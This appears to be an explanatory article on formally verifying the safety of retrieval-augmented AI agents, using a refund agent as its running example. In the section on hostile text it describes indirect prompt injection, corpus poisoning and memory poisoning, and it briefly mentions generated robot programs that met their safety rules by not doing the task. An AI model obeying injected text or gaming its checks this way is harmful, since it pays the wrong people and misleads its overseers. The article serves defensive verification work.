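# Safety guarantees for autonomous retrieval-augmented agents: what formal verification can and cannot establish

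## How a retrieval-augmented agent works and what a formal guarantee is

A large language model answers using information stored in its weights during training, and the weights don't change after training ends. To work around this, retrieval-augmented generation uses software to search a collection of documents, called the corpus, and add what it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The original form searches once and answers once. A retrieval-augmented agent can search many times, using the text it gets back to write a better query. Between searches, it can also act through tools such as a payment system or an email account.

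Formal verification means proving mathematical statements about a system. The proof uses a mathematical description of the system, called the formal model, and covers every run that the model allows, whereas a successful test shows only that one run went well. The specification states precisely what the system must satisfy. A formal guarantee about an agent has the form "every run of this formal model satisfies this specification, provided these assumptions hold". Much of the trouble with such guarantees is that the assumptions may not hold, or the formal model may not resemble the running software.

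### One pass of the loop

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The agent can search the shop's corpus of policies and help pages, read a customer's file, issue a refund of up to 200 euros, send an email, and write a note to a memory that lasts from one request to the next. Each search returns 5 passages, which are pieces of documents. The agent may make at most 12 tool calls per request, including searches.

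Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The orchestration code, the ordinary software that runs the loop, assembles an input from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and any notes in memory. The language model returns a request to search for the policy on damaged goods. The retriever, the component that selects passages for a query, returns five passages. The orchestration code adds them to the input, adds one to its count of tool calls, and calls the model again. This time the model might request a different action, such as reading the customer's file. The code checks that the request has the right format, executes it, records the result, and repeats the cycle until the model returns a final answer or the count reaches 12.

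Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) put the same loop into symbols in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a structured review of work on such agents. At step t the agent has a working memory Mₜ, which starts out as the user's request. The language model acts as a policy π(aₜ | Mₜ), a probability distribution over the next action given that memory. The action aₜ is a retrieval, a reasoning step, the use of a tool, or STOP. A retrieval with result oₜ gives Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}, and a reasoning step adds its conclusion in the same way. The loop ends at STOP or at a fixed limit on the number of steps. This is a finite-horizon partially observable Markov decision process, "partially observable" because the agent sees only the passages it retrieves, never the whole corpus. Mishra and colleagues add that a system can have this structure and still be unstable or unsafe.

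For a proof, the important division is between ordinary code and learned parts. The language model is learned, and usually so is the retriever, which turns queries and documents into vectors and fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Nearly everything else is code that programmers wrote, including the loop, the counter, the format check, the tools, and the memory store. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this arrangement in a commercial product, where a "harness" around the language model provides the core loop and execution logic.

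*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the reason for keeping the two sides apart. A sound program analysis can determine from a script's source every effect the script can produce. The language model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and the state of the decoding process, and the paper calls this side "fundamentally not amenable" to the same treatment. That is perhaps a little strong, since weights are a mathematical object too, but it seems right about what anyone can do today with a whole agent.

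### The loop as a transition system

A transition system has a set of states, some of which are starting states, a set of actions, and a rule for which states each action can lead to from a given state. A trace is one path through the system from a starting state. For the refund agent, a state could record the number of tool calls so far, whether the agent has read the customer's file, how much it has refunded, the contents of its memory, and all the text in the language model's input. A search moves the agent to a state where the call count is one higher and the model's input contains five more passages.

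A plain transition system records only whether a step is possible, whereas the policy in the decision process of Mishra and colleagues has probabilities. Nobody can write down a large language model's probabilities in a form that a proof could use, so a common approach is to assume that the model may return any output of the permitted type (the havoc assumption) and prove that the property holds for every such output. An output with a one-in-a-billion chance then counts as much as the most likely one.

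Whoever builds a formal model also chooses what to leave out of its states. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes a host agent that splits a user's task into subtasks and hands them to other agents and tools. One of the paper's formal models covers the host, another covers a subtask from creation to completion or failure, and the paper lists 30 properties across the two. In its example of an automated financial planner, no investment may happen before another agent has calculated the risk. This rule governs the order of the steps, but a formal model whose states record only that a subtask has finished cannot express whether the risk figure is any good.

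Three kinds of statement about traces come up again and again. The simplest is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. For the refund agent one invariant is

G(calls ≤ 12)

where G, from the notation called temporal logic, means "in every state of the trace". The proof takes two steps. The count is 0 at the start. The orchestration code executes a tool call only when the count is below 12 and then adds one, and no other step raises the count, so no transition can lead from a state with at most 12 calls to a state with more. What the language model returns plays no part in the argument.

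A safety property has the informal meaning "something bad never happens". Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated safety from liveness because they are essentially different things to prove, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, supplied formal definitions of both. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states (an execution that stops just repeats its final state for ever), and a program satisfies the property when all its sequences lie in the set. For a safety property, every violating sequence has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair the damage. The refund agent's version might be

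¬refund W read

where W stands for "weak until": no refund happens before the agent reads the customer's file, and if it never reads the file then no refund happens at all. A rule about order like this one turns into an invariant if the orchestration code keeps a flag that records whether the agent has read the file. The invariant is then G(¬read ⇒ ¬refund), and the two-step argument above works again.

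A liveness property means "something good eventually happens". An example is

G(request ⇒ F reply)

where F means "now or at some later point", so every request eventually gets a reply. Allegrini and colleagues put much the same requirement at the head of their list for the host agent. By Alpern and Schneider's definition, a property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can still continue into a sequence that satisfies it. A log of the refund agent's actions can therefore refute the rule about reading the file, and Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, notes that one can point to the very place where a safety violation occurs. No finite log refutes the promise of a reply, because the reply might come tomorrow. "At most 12 tool calls before the reply" sounds like a promise of progress but is a safety property, since a thirteenth call would be visible proof of a violation.

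Proving liveness requires a different kind of argument, based on a quantity that every pass lowers and that cannot fall forever (a well-founded measure). For the refund agent, the number of calls left, 12 − calls, does not qualify if the language model can spend a pass reasoning without calling a tool, because that pass leaves the number unchanged. The argument also fails if the payment system never responds. Proving that the agent will eventually reply therefore requires a limit on all passes and an assumption about the outside world, neither of which was needed to prove the limit on calls.

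Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agent replies to every request and never refunds before reading the file" combines a liveness property about replies with a safety property about refunds. An engineer can prove the safety property even if the liveness property depends on a payment provider working correctly.

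### Proving, checking and estimating

In model checking, which is the automatic method, an engineer writes a formal model with finitely many states and a program searches it exhaustively. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes the standard procedure. The tool negates the property, turns the negation into an automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, combines this automaton with the formal model, and looks for a path that belongs to both. Any such path is a counterexample that the engineer can read. If there is none, the property holds. A formal model of the refund agent that keeps only the count (13 values) and the flag for the customer's file (2 values) has at most 26 states, which a model checker can search easily. But this model leaves out the text of the passages, so it can't be used to check any property that depends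 on what a passage contains. According to the review, current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions but not plans of 50 to 500 or more. An agent limited to 12 calls is well within that range, but one that works on a code repository all night probably isn't.

Deductive proof replaces the search with a logical argument that covers all states at once, even infinitely many. The proof of G(calls ≤ 12) was a small example. For real software, people write such arguments in languages like Dafny or proof assistants like Rocq, and a program checks each step. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for agents. If a simple formal model stays safe whatever the language model returns, and every step of the detailed system matches a permitted step of the simple one in a way that carries the safety condition over (a refinement), then every trace of the detailed system is safe.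 The theorem is short, but establishing its two premises for an actual program is laborious. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues rate theorem proving as the highest level of assurance but say that so far it works only for agents whose plans are code. Even a finished proof relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct but has not been proved, such as the program that checks the proof.

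Neither method can settle how often the refund agent applies the wrong policy to a broken kettle, but one can run the agent many times and compute a statistical bound. If 3,000 independent runs show no failure, the true failure rate is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of 3,000 clean runs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, roughly 5%. A shop with 10,000 requests a day could still see ten failures a day. ProbGuard, a monitoring system in the review, learns a Markov chain (states with probabilities of moving between them) from observed traces and estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state, with a guarantee that the estimate is probably close to the truth. It is the only one of the 38 studies that builds on probabilistic methods, which is surprising because the agents' behavior is random. Bounds like these assume that future requests resemble the sample, so they may not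 hold when an attacker deliberately chooses inputs that differ from it.

### Where hostile text gets in

The agent is open to attack because it reads text that strangers may have written. In an indirect prompt injection, that text contains instructions that the language model then follows. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes this from direct injection, where the instruction arrives in the user's query instead of through retrieval. For example, a comment on one of the shop's help pages might tell the support agent to refund 200 euros to whoever is asking. Mishra and colleagues point out that every further search is another chance to retrieve such a passage. The refund agent needs one call to read the customer's file and one to issue the refund, which leaves ten searches, or up to fifty passages, before the refund is made. Injected instructions can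 also arrive through tool outputs, since the customer's file probably contains emails the customer wrote.

*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attack as appending a string δ to the input x in a way that changes the agent's behaviour and leads to at least one tool call outside its authorised set. This definition is precise enough to use in a proof, but it is too narrow. If the authorised set lists only tools and spending limits, it permits the refund agent to send 180 euros to the wrong person. An attack that causes this refund would not count under the definition, so a system proved free of attacks as defined could still make the payment.

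In corpus poisoning, in the same paper's terms, the attacker inserts an entry k* into the document store so that the retriever returns k* for some target query. The entry need not contain any instruction. It could be a false policy page saying that customers may claim for damage up to ten years after purchase, which a filter that looks for commands would not flag. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports an attack called PoisonedRAG in which as few as five planted documents corrupted the targeted answers more than 90% of the time. It also cites an analysis that found no overlap between the defences needed against manipulation during retrieval and those needed against earlier corruption of the store.

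Memory poisoning puts hostile or false text into the agent's lasting memory, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that whoever can write there can influence every later retrieval. An attacker doesn't need access to the refund agent's memory store, because the agent has a tool for writing notes, and an injected passage could lead it to note that a certain customer has standing approval for refunds. Mishra and colleagues observe that such a compromise can outlast the session, a logout and a change of device, and that it is hard to detect because the corruption is specific to one user's history.

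The three attacks affect different parts of a transition system. An injection changes the action that the language model returns, which the havoc assumption already leaves unconstrained. A poisoned corpus changes what a search can add to the state, for every request that uses the corpus. A poisoned memory changes the starting state of the next request, so an invariance proof that assumes a clean memory at the start does not cover any request after the poisoning. A proof that holds for all possible contents of memory and passages avoids this problem, but it usually establishes limits on actions, such as the limit of 12 calls. Showing that hostile text cannot influence a choice within those limits requires a stronger property, noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted text cannot change the protected decision.

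### What is still missing

Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task, as opposed to single steps. They also give the evidence for seven of the field's nine principal claims their lowest certainty grade. They acknowledge that their coverage is incomplete, because a repeated search in September 2026 found ten eligible papers that the original search in May had missed. Their conclusion about existing systems therefore deserves some caution, although it agrees with Mishra and colleagues' finding that retrieval agents in particular are built with rules of thumb and prompt engineering, without theorems that bound the loop.

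Closing two of the gaps listed in *SoK* requires theorems. One is a set of "state-transition convergence bounds" for the retrieval loop. When an agent reformulates its own queries, each query can drift a little further from what the user asked, and current systems respond by stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps. This guarantees only that the loop ends, so the refund agent stops after 12 calls whether or not it has found the right policy. A convergence bound would show that successive searches settle down, and how fast. Stating such a theorem requires a measure of distance between states (perhaps between queries or between sets of passages), but Mishra and colleagues name the bound as a criterion without specifying the measure.

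The other gap is recovery after a successful attack. Mishra and colleagues ask for "provable state recovery rates" once hostile text has entered an agent's memory, and they regard present defences, mostly input filters and fixed guardrails, as superficial. The phrase is slightly odd, since a rate is measured over a sample of attacks, while a proof would cover all of them. They most likely mean a proved lower bound on how often the system returns to an uncorrupted state. The phrase also doesn't specify how much of the state must be recovered. Deleting the false note about standing approval restores the refund agent's memory, but it doesn't recover the money already refunded because of the note.

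## Choosing a property that can be proved and writing it down

Before anyone can prove that the refund agent is safe, the shop has to decide what it wants proved. It might want to prove that no refund exceeds 200 euros, that retrieved text cannot determine who receives a refund, that every request eventually gets an answer, and that every answer is true. These belong to four different classes of property. The orchestration code can enforce the first just by checking requests and refusing some of them, but it cannot enforce the other three this way.

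### Limits on actions

A limit on actions applies to requests that the orchestration code checks before carrying them out. If refunds are limited to 200 euros and the language model requests one for 350, the code rejects it regardless of why the model made the request. This works if every refund passes through the check (complete mediation) and the rule uses only information available to the code, such as amounts, recipients and the order of calls.

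*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) characterises the policies that this kind of mechanism can enforce. Its monitor watches one run and halts it when the next step would break the policy. The monitor sees only the run so far, so it cannot enforce a policy that depends on what would have happened in another run. It should halt a run only if no continuation would have been acceptable, because otherwise it would sometimes stop a good run. Every bad run must also become recognisably bad after finitely many steps, or the monitor would never halt it. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result as showing that execution monitoring can enforce only safety properties, and then refine it.

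A monitor can't enforce every safety property by halting the agent. "Every request gets a reply within 24 hours" is a safety property, since a violation is visible in the log once the deadline passes. But halting the agent can't prevent that violation, because the deadline still passes.

### Limits on influence

Suppose Anna asks for a refund on a kettle and the agent pays 180 euros to Boris. The tool and the amount are permitted. Perhaps Boris gave Anna the kettle and she asked the shop to pay him back, or a comment on a help page contained an instruction to pay him. The log may contain both the request and the comment without showing which one led the agent to pay Boris. To find out, one would have to repeat the request without the comment and see whether the recipient changes.

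A claim about influence is therefore a claim about pairs of runs. If two runs have the same request and trusted data and differ only in the retrieved text, the recipient must be the same in both. *Enforceable Security Policies* uses information flow as its example of a policy that no test of single executions can define, so a monitor that watches one run cannot enforce it.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines this class generally. An ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system satisfies it when the set of all the system's traces is one of them. For the refund agent, the hyperproperty contains every set in which no two traces have the same trusted data but different recipients. Clarkson and Schneider also count service-level agreements as hyperproperties. A limit on average response time is an example, since one slow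 reply doesn't violate it.

Standard temporal logic can't express the rule about Boris, because, as Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) point out, its formulas refer to one path at a time. Their logic HyperLTL adds variables that stand for whole runs. A simplified version of the rule is

∀π ∀π′. G(trusted_π = trusted_π′) ⇒ G(recipient_π = recipient_π′)

where π and π′ are any two runs of the agent. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the older theory to language-model agents. It classes their guardrails as execution monitors and concludes that they cannot enforce certain restrictions on the purpose for which an agent uses information, which the paper treats as a matter of information flow.

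The orchestration code can still guarantee the shop's rule by taking the recipient from the login record of whoever opened the request and ignoring any recipient that the language model proposes. Then G(refund ⇒ recipient = requester) holds in every run, so retrieved text can't change the recipient. This rule is stricter than the one the shop asked for, because Anna can no longer have the money sent to Boris. Retrieved text can still influence whether the agent pays at all.

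### Progress and truth

"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, and halting an agent never produces an answer. But orchestration code can also add actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which applies enforcement theory to tool-using agents, notes that monitors that can both suppress and insert actions, called edit automata, enforce a larger class of properties than monitors that can only halt. If the refund agent reaches its limit on passes without an answer, the code could send a fixed message saying that a staff member will reply. The customer then gets some kind of answer, provided the email system works.

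Another approach is to replace the promise with a safety property that keeps its fulfilment possible. Dubray (2026), in *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, examined the payment software of his own restaurant, which was required never to lose a successful card charge. "The system eventually records every charge" would be a liveness property, and his formal model did not assume that the recovery process ever runs. He therefore checked that the system never reaches a state where the charge has succeeded, the register shows it as declined or cancelled, and there is neither a payment record nor a note from which a later clean-up could find it. The checker found violations, and after he patched the software the rule held. This shows that recovery remains possible, but not that it happens. The equivalent property for the refund agent is that it never closes a request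 without either a reply or an entry in the staff's queue.

Truth is harder because the formal model usually has nothing to compare the answer with. One can write G(answer ⇒ true(answer)), but no variable in the refund agent's state records whether the law gives the customer two years to complain. The code can check claims against database records, such as a statement in the agent's email that the shop has refunded 180 euros. It can also check that a quoted sentence appears in the passage the agent cites. It cannot check that the passage is genuine or that the language model understood it, so for these the shop has to rely on measurement, or on bounds that depend on assumptions about the corpus.

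### From a sentence to a formula

Even a limit on actions can go wrong on the way into logic. The obvious formula for "no refund above 200 euros" is

G(refund ⇒ amount ≤ 200)

If the orchestration code rejects larger amounts, the proof takes one line. But the agent has 12 calls per request and needs only one to read the customer's file, so it can issue 11 refunds of 200 euros each. It can pay out 2,200 euros without violating the formula. The shop presumably meant

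G(total ≤ 200)

where total is the sum refunded so far. The English sentence doesn't settle what the total covers. If the code resets it for each request, a customer can simply write again, so the shop probably wants a total for each order, kept between requests.

Plain temporal logic also cannot add up amounts, so the code has to store the total as part of its state. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model pipelines. Ordinary past-time temporal logic can express "an alarm fires within k steps", but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs a finite encoding or a richer language with arithmetic.

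The earlier rule about reading the customer's file, ¬refund W read, has a gap too. It doesn't say whose file. The agent could read Anna's file and then refund Boris. A better version has a variable for the customer:

G ∀c (refund(c) ⇒ P read(c))

where P means "at some earlier point". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses a logic of this kind, metric first-order temporal logic, for policies that span several tool calls, because its formulas can quantify over data.

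Sometimes the formula is correct, but the formal model is too small to include the failure it is meant to rule out. Dubray wanted to rule out double charges, but his first model contained only one payment attempt, so it could not represent a customer paying twice in two attempts. He built a second model with two attempts and found another gap in the software.

Mistakes of this sort also appear in published papers. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) gives the general form of a monitor's rule as G(trigger ⇒ F[1,k] completion), where F[1,k] means "within k steps" and the completion is an action that the monitor should forbid. As written, the formula requires the forbidden action after every trigger, so a monitor that flags violations would flag an agent for avoiding that action. The intended formula most likely has a negation in front of F. This is probably a slip of notation, but a model checker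 would accept the formula as written.

### Translation by language models

Few people who know a shop's refund rules can write temporal logic. A language model can translate the rules for them, but the translation may change what the rules mean. Dantas and colleagues' survey calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field, and its main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language preserved the original meaning.

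Both numbers come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They gave language models English descriptions of toy planning problems (stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, painting floor tiles) and asked for the same problems in PDDL, a language that planning software can read. Because different PDDL texts can describe the same problem, the benchmark compares two texts by turning each into a graph of objects and facts, adding the facts that every reachable goal state must contain, and testing whether the graphs match. Without training for the task, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote PDDL that parsed in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The 34.2% is the best result in the study, from Google's Gemma 2 27B after fine-tuning.

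These numbers are a poor guide to current models. Many of the 2024 errors came from models declaring types for objects in domains that had none, which is more a failure to follow the supplied format than a misreading of the task. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that half of the benchmark's 6,172 floor-tile descriptions contradict their reference answers. These contradictory descriptions make up about a fifth of all the test problems, too few to account for most of GPT-4o's failures. But when they tried Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of 300 problems, 242 of which had consistent references, it got 239 right at the first attempt.

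The problem persists on less familiar material. On two benchmarks of constraint problems, the same model's first attempts led to the right answer 40.4% and 61.6% of the time. In logic and planning, nearly all the wrong formalizations that Vaccarino and colleagues saw ran without an error message. None of these benchmarks tests safety rules for agents, so the error rate for those rules is unknown. A PDDL problem file, for example, describes a starting state and a goal, which is different from a rule such as "no refund before reading the file". Dantas and colleagues found no study that reported a rate of wrong meanings below 10% on open-ended tasks.

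There is only weak evidence that a second language model can reliably check the translation. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) compared such a critic's judgements with their own on 24 translations. The two agreed on 13, little better than a coin toss, and 3 of the 12 translations that the critic accepted misstated the task. The sample is small, and a stronger model than the critic they used, GPT-4.1-mini, might do better. Self-review can also introduce errors. In experiments by Vaccarino and colleagues, models that reviewed and rewrote their own formalizations broke 11.8% of those that had been correct. This fell to 1.3% when fixed checks replaced the reviewer and a rewrite was kept only if the checks found fewer faults than before.

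Fixed checks still don't detect when the translation leaves out a rule, because the remaining rules run without errors. This mistake is especially dangerous in a safety specification, since a proof usually gets easier with fewer rules.

### When the proof is right and the program is unsafe

Wu, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *MAGS*, show an omission at a lower level, in the formal description of the tools. They had language models produce programs together with machine-checked safety proofs. For each domain, people wrote a small logical foundation, and language models extended it with descriptions of what each library function does. The researchers audited a random fifth of these descriptions. Each library also had to accept three safe test programs and reject three unsafe ones. The researchers then froze the descriptions so that the models writing the proofs couldn't weaken them to make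 the proofs easier.

All 220 programs received a proof that the Dafny verifier accepted. The researchers then ran independent safety checks that the models had not seen. The 100 programs for graphics processors and the 20 for robot arms all passed, but only 82 of the 100 terminal scripts did. The 18 failures clustered around privileged access and concurrency, where the formal descriptions didn't fully represent the effects that matter for security. (The robot programs had a different problem, since the first versions met their safety rules largely by not doing the task.)

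The refund agent could fail in the same way. If the formal description of its email tool includes the recipient and the text but omits attachments, a proof that the agent never emails one customer's data to another does not cover attached files. Developers can look for such gaps with little effort by using test programs, as *MAGS* does. They write down a few runs that the specification should reject, such as the 11 refunds of 200 euros, and check whether it does. These tests catch only the failures that someone has thought of.

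### Finding the rules in the first place

Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find more possible failures. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT for systems where accidents can happen even when no component has broken. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid. For the shop, these might be paying people who have no claim to the money, failing to give customers what they are owed, and leaking personal data. The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what: the staff set the policies, the agent issues refunds and sends emails, and the payment system reports back.

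The analyst then takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a loss. STPA has four standard prompts:

- The controller doesn't give the action when it should. A customer with a broken kettle gets no refund, which points to a rule about progress.
- The controller gives the action when it shouldn't. The agent pays the wrong person or pays twice for one order, which points to limits on actions.
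- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The agent refunds before reading the file.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. This hardly applies to a single refund, but it does apply to searching, which can end before the agent has found the right policy.

Finally, the analyst asks why the controller might do each of these things, looking especially for false beliefs about the system it controls. The refund agent might pay the wrong person because of a planted note in its memory, which leads to a limit on influence. It might also pay twice if the payment system processes a refund but the confirmation never arrives, because the agent then treats the first attempt as failed. A total of confirmed refunds would miss the first refund, so the rule has to count every refund the agent has sent until the payment system confirms that it did not go through.

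## Bounding the loop: steps, spending, drift and harmful actions over long runs

Several of the shop's rules depend on a count, such as the number of tool calls or euros refunded. Counting is also the easiest way to prove that the agent stops, because ordinary code can keep the count.

### A counter that falls at every step

Since the language model can reason without calling a tool, the shop counts passes through the loop instead of tool calls. Each pass begins with a call to the language model. If the model returns a valid tool request, the code executes it and starts the next pass. If the model returns a final answer, the loop ends. If it returns anything else, or nothing before a timeout, the code retries the call up to twice. If the third attempt also fails, or if 12 passes end without a final answer, the code hands the request to a staff member.

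Let n be three times the number of passes not yet started, plus the number of attempts left in the current pass. At the start, 11 passes have not yet started and the first has three attempts left, so n = 36. A retry lowers n by 1. A valid tool request lowers it by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how many retries the pass leaves unused. Since n can't fall below zero, the agent makes at most 36 calls to the language model. If each call uses at most 8,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), a request uses at most 288,000 tokens.

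The proof assumes nothing about the language model. What the model returns decides which branch the code takes, but every branch lowers n or ends the loop, and only the code can write to n. An attacker who controlled every reply could waste all 36 calls but could not trigger a 37th. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, proves a similar theorem for a loop in which one language model drafts an answer and another criticises it. The theorem covers any sequence of drafts, including one chosen by an attacker, because the limit on rounds applies unconditionally and no setting disables it.

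The proof assumes that every call returns, so it depends on the timeouts. With 60 seconds for each model call and 30 for each tool call, the waiting adds up to at most 42 minutes. The code must also enforce the limit of 8,000 tokens on input and output together. By the last pass the agent may have made 11 searches and collected 55 passages. At 300 tokens each, these come to 16,500 tokens, so the code must drop or shorten some of them before it calls the model. The bound then holds, though the answer may well be worse.

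The bound also covers only one request. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop could pay for 2.88 billion tokens daily, and the proof does not limit how many requests people can send.

### Feedback paths that the counter misses

The argument no longer holds if any path leads back to the language model without lowering n. Suppose the shop adds a validator that checks the agent's draft email against the refund policy, and the code restarts the agent with n reset to 36 whenever a draft fails. Each run still ends within 36 calls, but nothing limits the number of runs, so the agent can use any number of tokens if its drafts keep failing.

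*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 6,549 public repositories of agent software for loops like this. The search program, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), reads the source code without running it. It turns each project into a graph whose nodes include loops, model calls, tool calls and places where stored text grows. It also adds connections that agent frameworks make implicitly, for example when a framework calls a tool that the programmer registered in another file. A group of nodes that can all reach one another is a candidate for an endless loop.

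For each candidate, IAL-Scan checks whether some limit covers the whole path back to the start. An exit that depends on the language model's output doesn't count as a limit. Neither does a cap on an inner agent when an outer loop keeps calling that agent, which is the mistake in the validator example.

This analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered them down to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects, by reading the code. The other six had a working limit that was hard to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations. The most common fault, found in 17 cases, was a retry without a cap. For example, when the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the reply isn't empty. Each retry also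 makes the next input longer.

Fewer than 1% of the repositories had a confirmed fault, but nobody knows how many faults the search missed. Hou and colleagues found seven more by checking alerts from two other detection methods. When they repeated the filtering step twice, the language model kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 real faults. A clean result from IAL-Scan is therefore useful evidence about a project, but it can't replace a proof that a single counter covers every path.

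### What a run can cost

Agents should sometimes restart finished work, and *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves a bound for agents that do. Each step has a worker, a separate checker that the worker can't modify, and a limit on attempts. A step that fails permanently may send work back to an earlier step, which resets the attempts available to that earlier step and everything that follows from it. The number of attempts left can therefore rise during a run, so a proof can't rely on that number alone.

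Their proof uses a pair of numbers, the restarts left for the whole run and the attempts left in the current round. The number of attempts left can rise only when the number of restarts left falls. With at most R restarts, the total number of attempts is at most R + 1 times the sum of the steps' attempt limits. If the shop lets its validator restart the agent at most twice, the agent runs at most three times and uses at most 108 model calls and 864,000 tokens.

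The limit R has to apply to the whole run. If each step had its own limit on restarts, two steps could send work back to each other forever without either appearing to reach its limit. The count must also survive a crash, so the software reads it from a permanent log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard to see whether a test would detect the change, the test never finished.

An operator can calculate the maximum number of attempts from the configuration before the run starts. Bounding spending or time also requires a limit on each attempt, and the real maximum depends on when the code checks that limit. Suppose the shop allows 100,000 tokens per request but the code checks the total only between model calls. A call that starts at 99,999 can use another 8,000, so the real maximum is 107,999. The software in *Bounded Loops* enforces its ceiling during an attempt and reserves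 part of it for writing a note about unfinished work. It never interrupts the checker, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. A run can therefore exceed its time limit by the length of the last check.

In their statement of scope, Bhardwaj and colleagues list two properties as proved, that the run terminates and that it never counts as done without a checker's verdict on every step. They describe the rest as tested. The limit on the number of attempts is therefore the best-supported part of the spending limit. They also found six cases in their own project where they had declared a limit but no code enforced it, which shows how easily the other parts can fail.

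Extra attempts have another cost, which is easy to overlook. If a checker wrongly accepts a bad draft with probability q, and its mistakes on different drafts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k bad drafts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For q = 5%, this is 14% over three attempts and 46% over twelve. Bhardwaj and colleagues make this point about an earlier design, whose termination proof allows retries but whose reliability formula omits them.

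The true value of q is hard to find. Their checkers accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but the same tests had guided repairs to the checkers. When the results were damaged in a new way, the checkers accepted 23.3% of them. If an agent's bad drafts were accepted at that rate, at least one would get through in three attempts 55% of the time. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful. It could be too high, because a checker with fixed rules rejects the same bad draft every time, or too low, because an agent that reads the reasons for a rejection may learn what the checker overlooks.

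### Stopping without converging

A limit on passes stops the agent regardless of its progress, but Shrivastava's loop is also meant to stop once the answer has settled. An embedding model turns each draft into a vector, and the code measures the distance between successive drafts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Identical drafts have a distance of 0, and drafts whose vectors are at right angles have a distance of 1. The loop ends early when two distances in a row fall below 0.06.

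In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed a theorem that the drafts converge to a unique fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because it relied on a property that nobody has proved for language models, and now only conjectures that the distances shrink. Tests on 60 questions that each required facts from several passages partly supported the conjecture. The distances shrank on average over six rounds, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs.

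Stopping when the drafts settled used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality, though the scores were too noisy to rule out a small one. The settled drafts were not the best ones, since choosing the highest-scoring round of each run would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the first draft did no worse than running all six rounds. A small model with 8 billion parameters both wrote and judged the answers, so a stronger one might behave differently. More importantly here, the code supplied all the passages at the start and the loop never searched again, so the experiment is a poor guide to an agent that keeps rewriting its own queries.

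Small steps do not guarantee that such an agent won't drift. A distance of 0.06 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees, so five such steps in the same direction turn a query's vector by about 100 degrees. The last query could then have very little to do with the first.

Ruling this out takes a bound on the distance from a fixed target. Let e(t) be the distance, after t passes, between the agent's state and the state it ought to reach, which might be the right set of passages. Suppose that each pass multiplies the old error by at most α and adds a new error of at most ε:

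e(t+1) ≤ α e(t) + ε

Applying the inequality t times gives

e(t) ≤ αᵗ e(0) + ε(1 + α + α² + … + αᵗ⁻¹)

If α is below 1, the first term shrinks toward zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − α), so the long-run error is at most ε/(1 − α). With e(0) = 1, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.25, and the bound after 12 passes is 0.30. With α = 0.95 the limit is 1, so the agent may end up as far from the target as it began. With α = 1 the bound rises by 0.05 on every pass.

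Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this limit in *AOI* for an agent system that repairs faults in cloud services. The system repeatedly uses a language model to condense its logs, much as the refund agent would have to do to fit 55 passages into 8,000 tokens. Their proof is valid if the inequality holds, but they assume the inequality rather than prove it. They link α to the overlap between successive windows of text and assume that the overlap is more than half, so that α is below 1, but their implementation uses an overlap of exactly half. Their experiments measure task success, recovery time and how much diagnostic information survives the condensing (92.8%), but not α.

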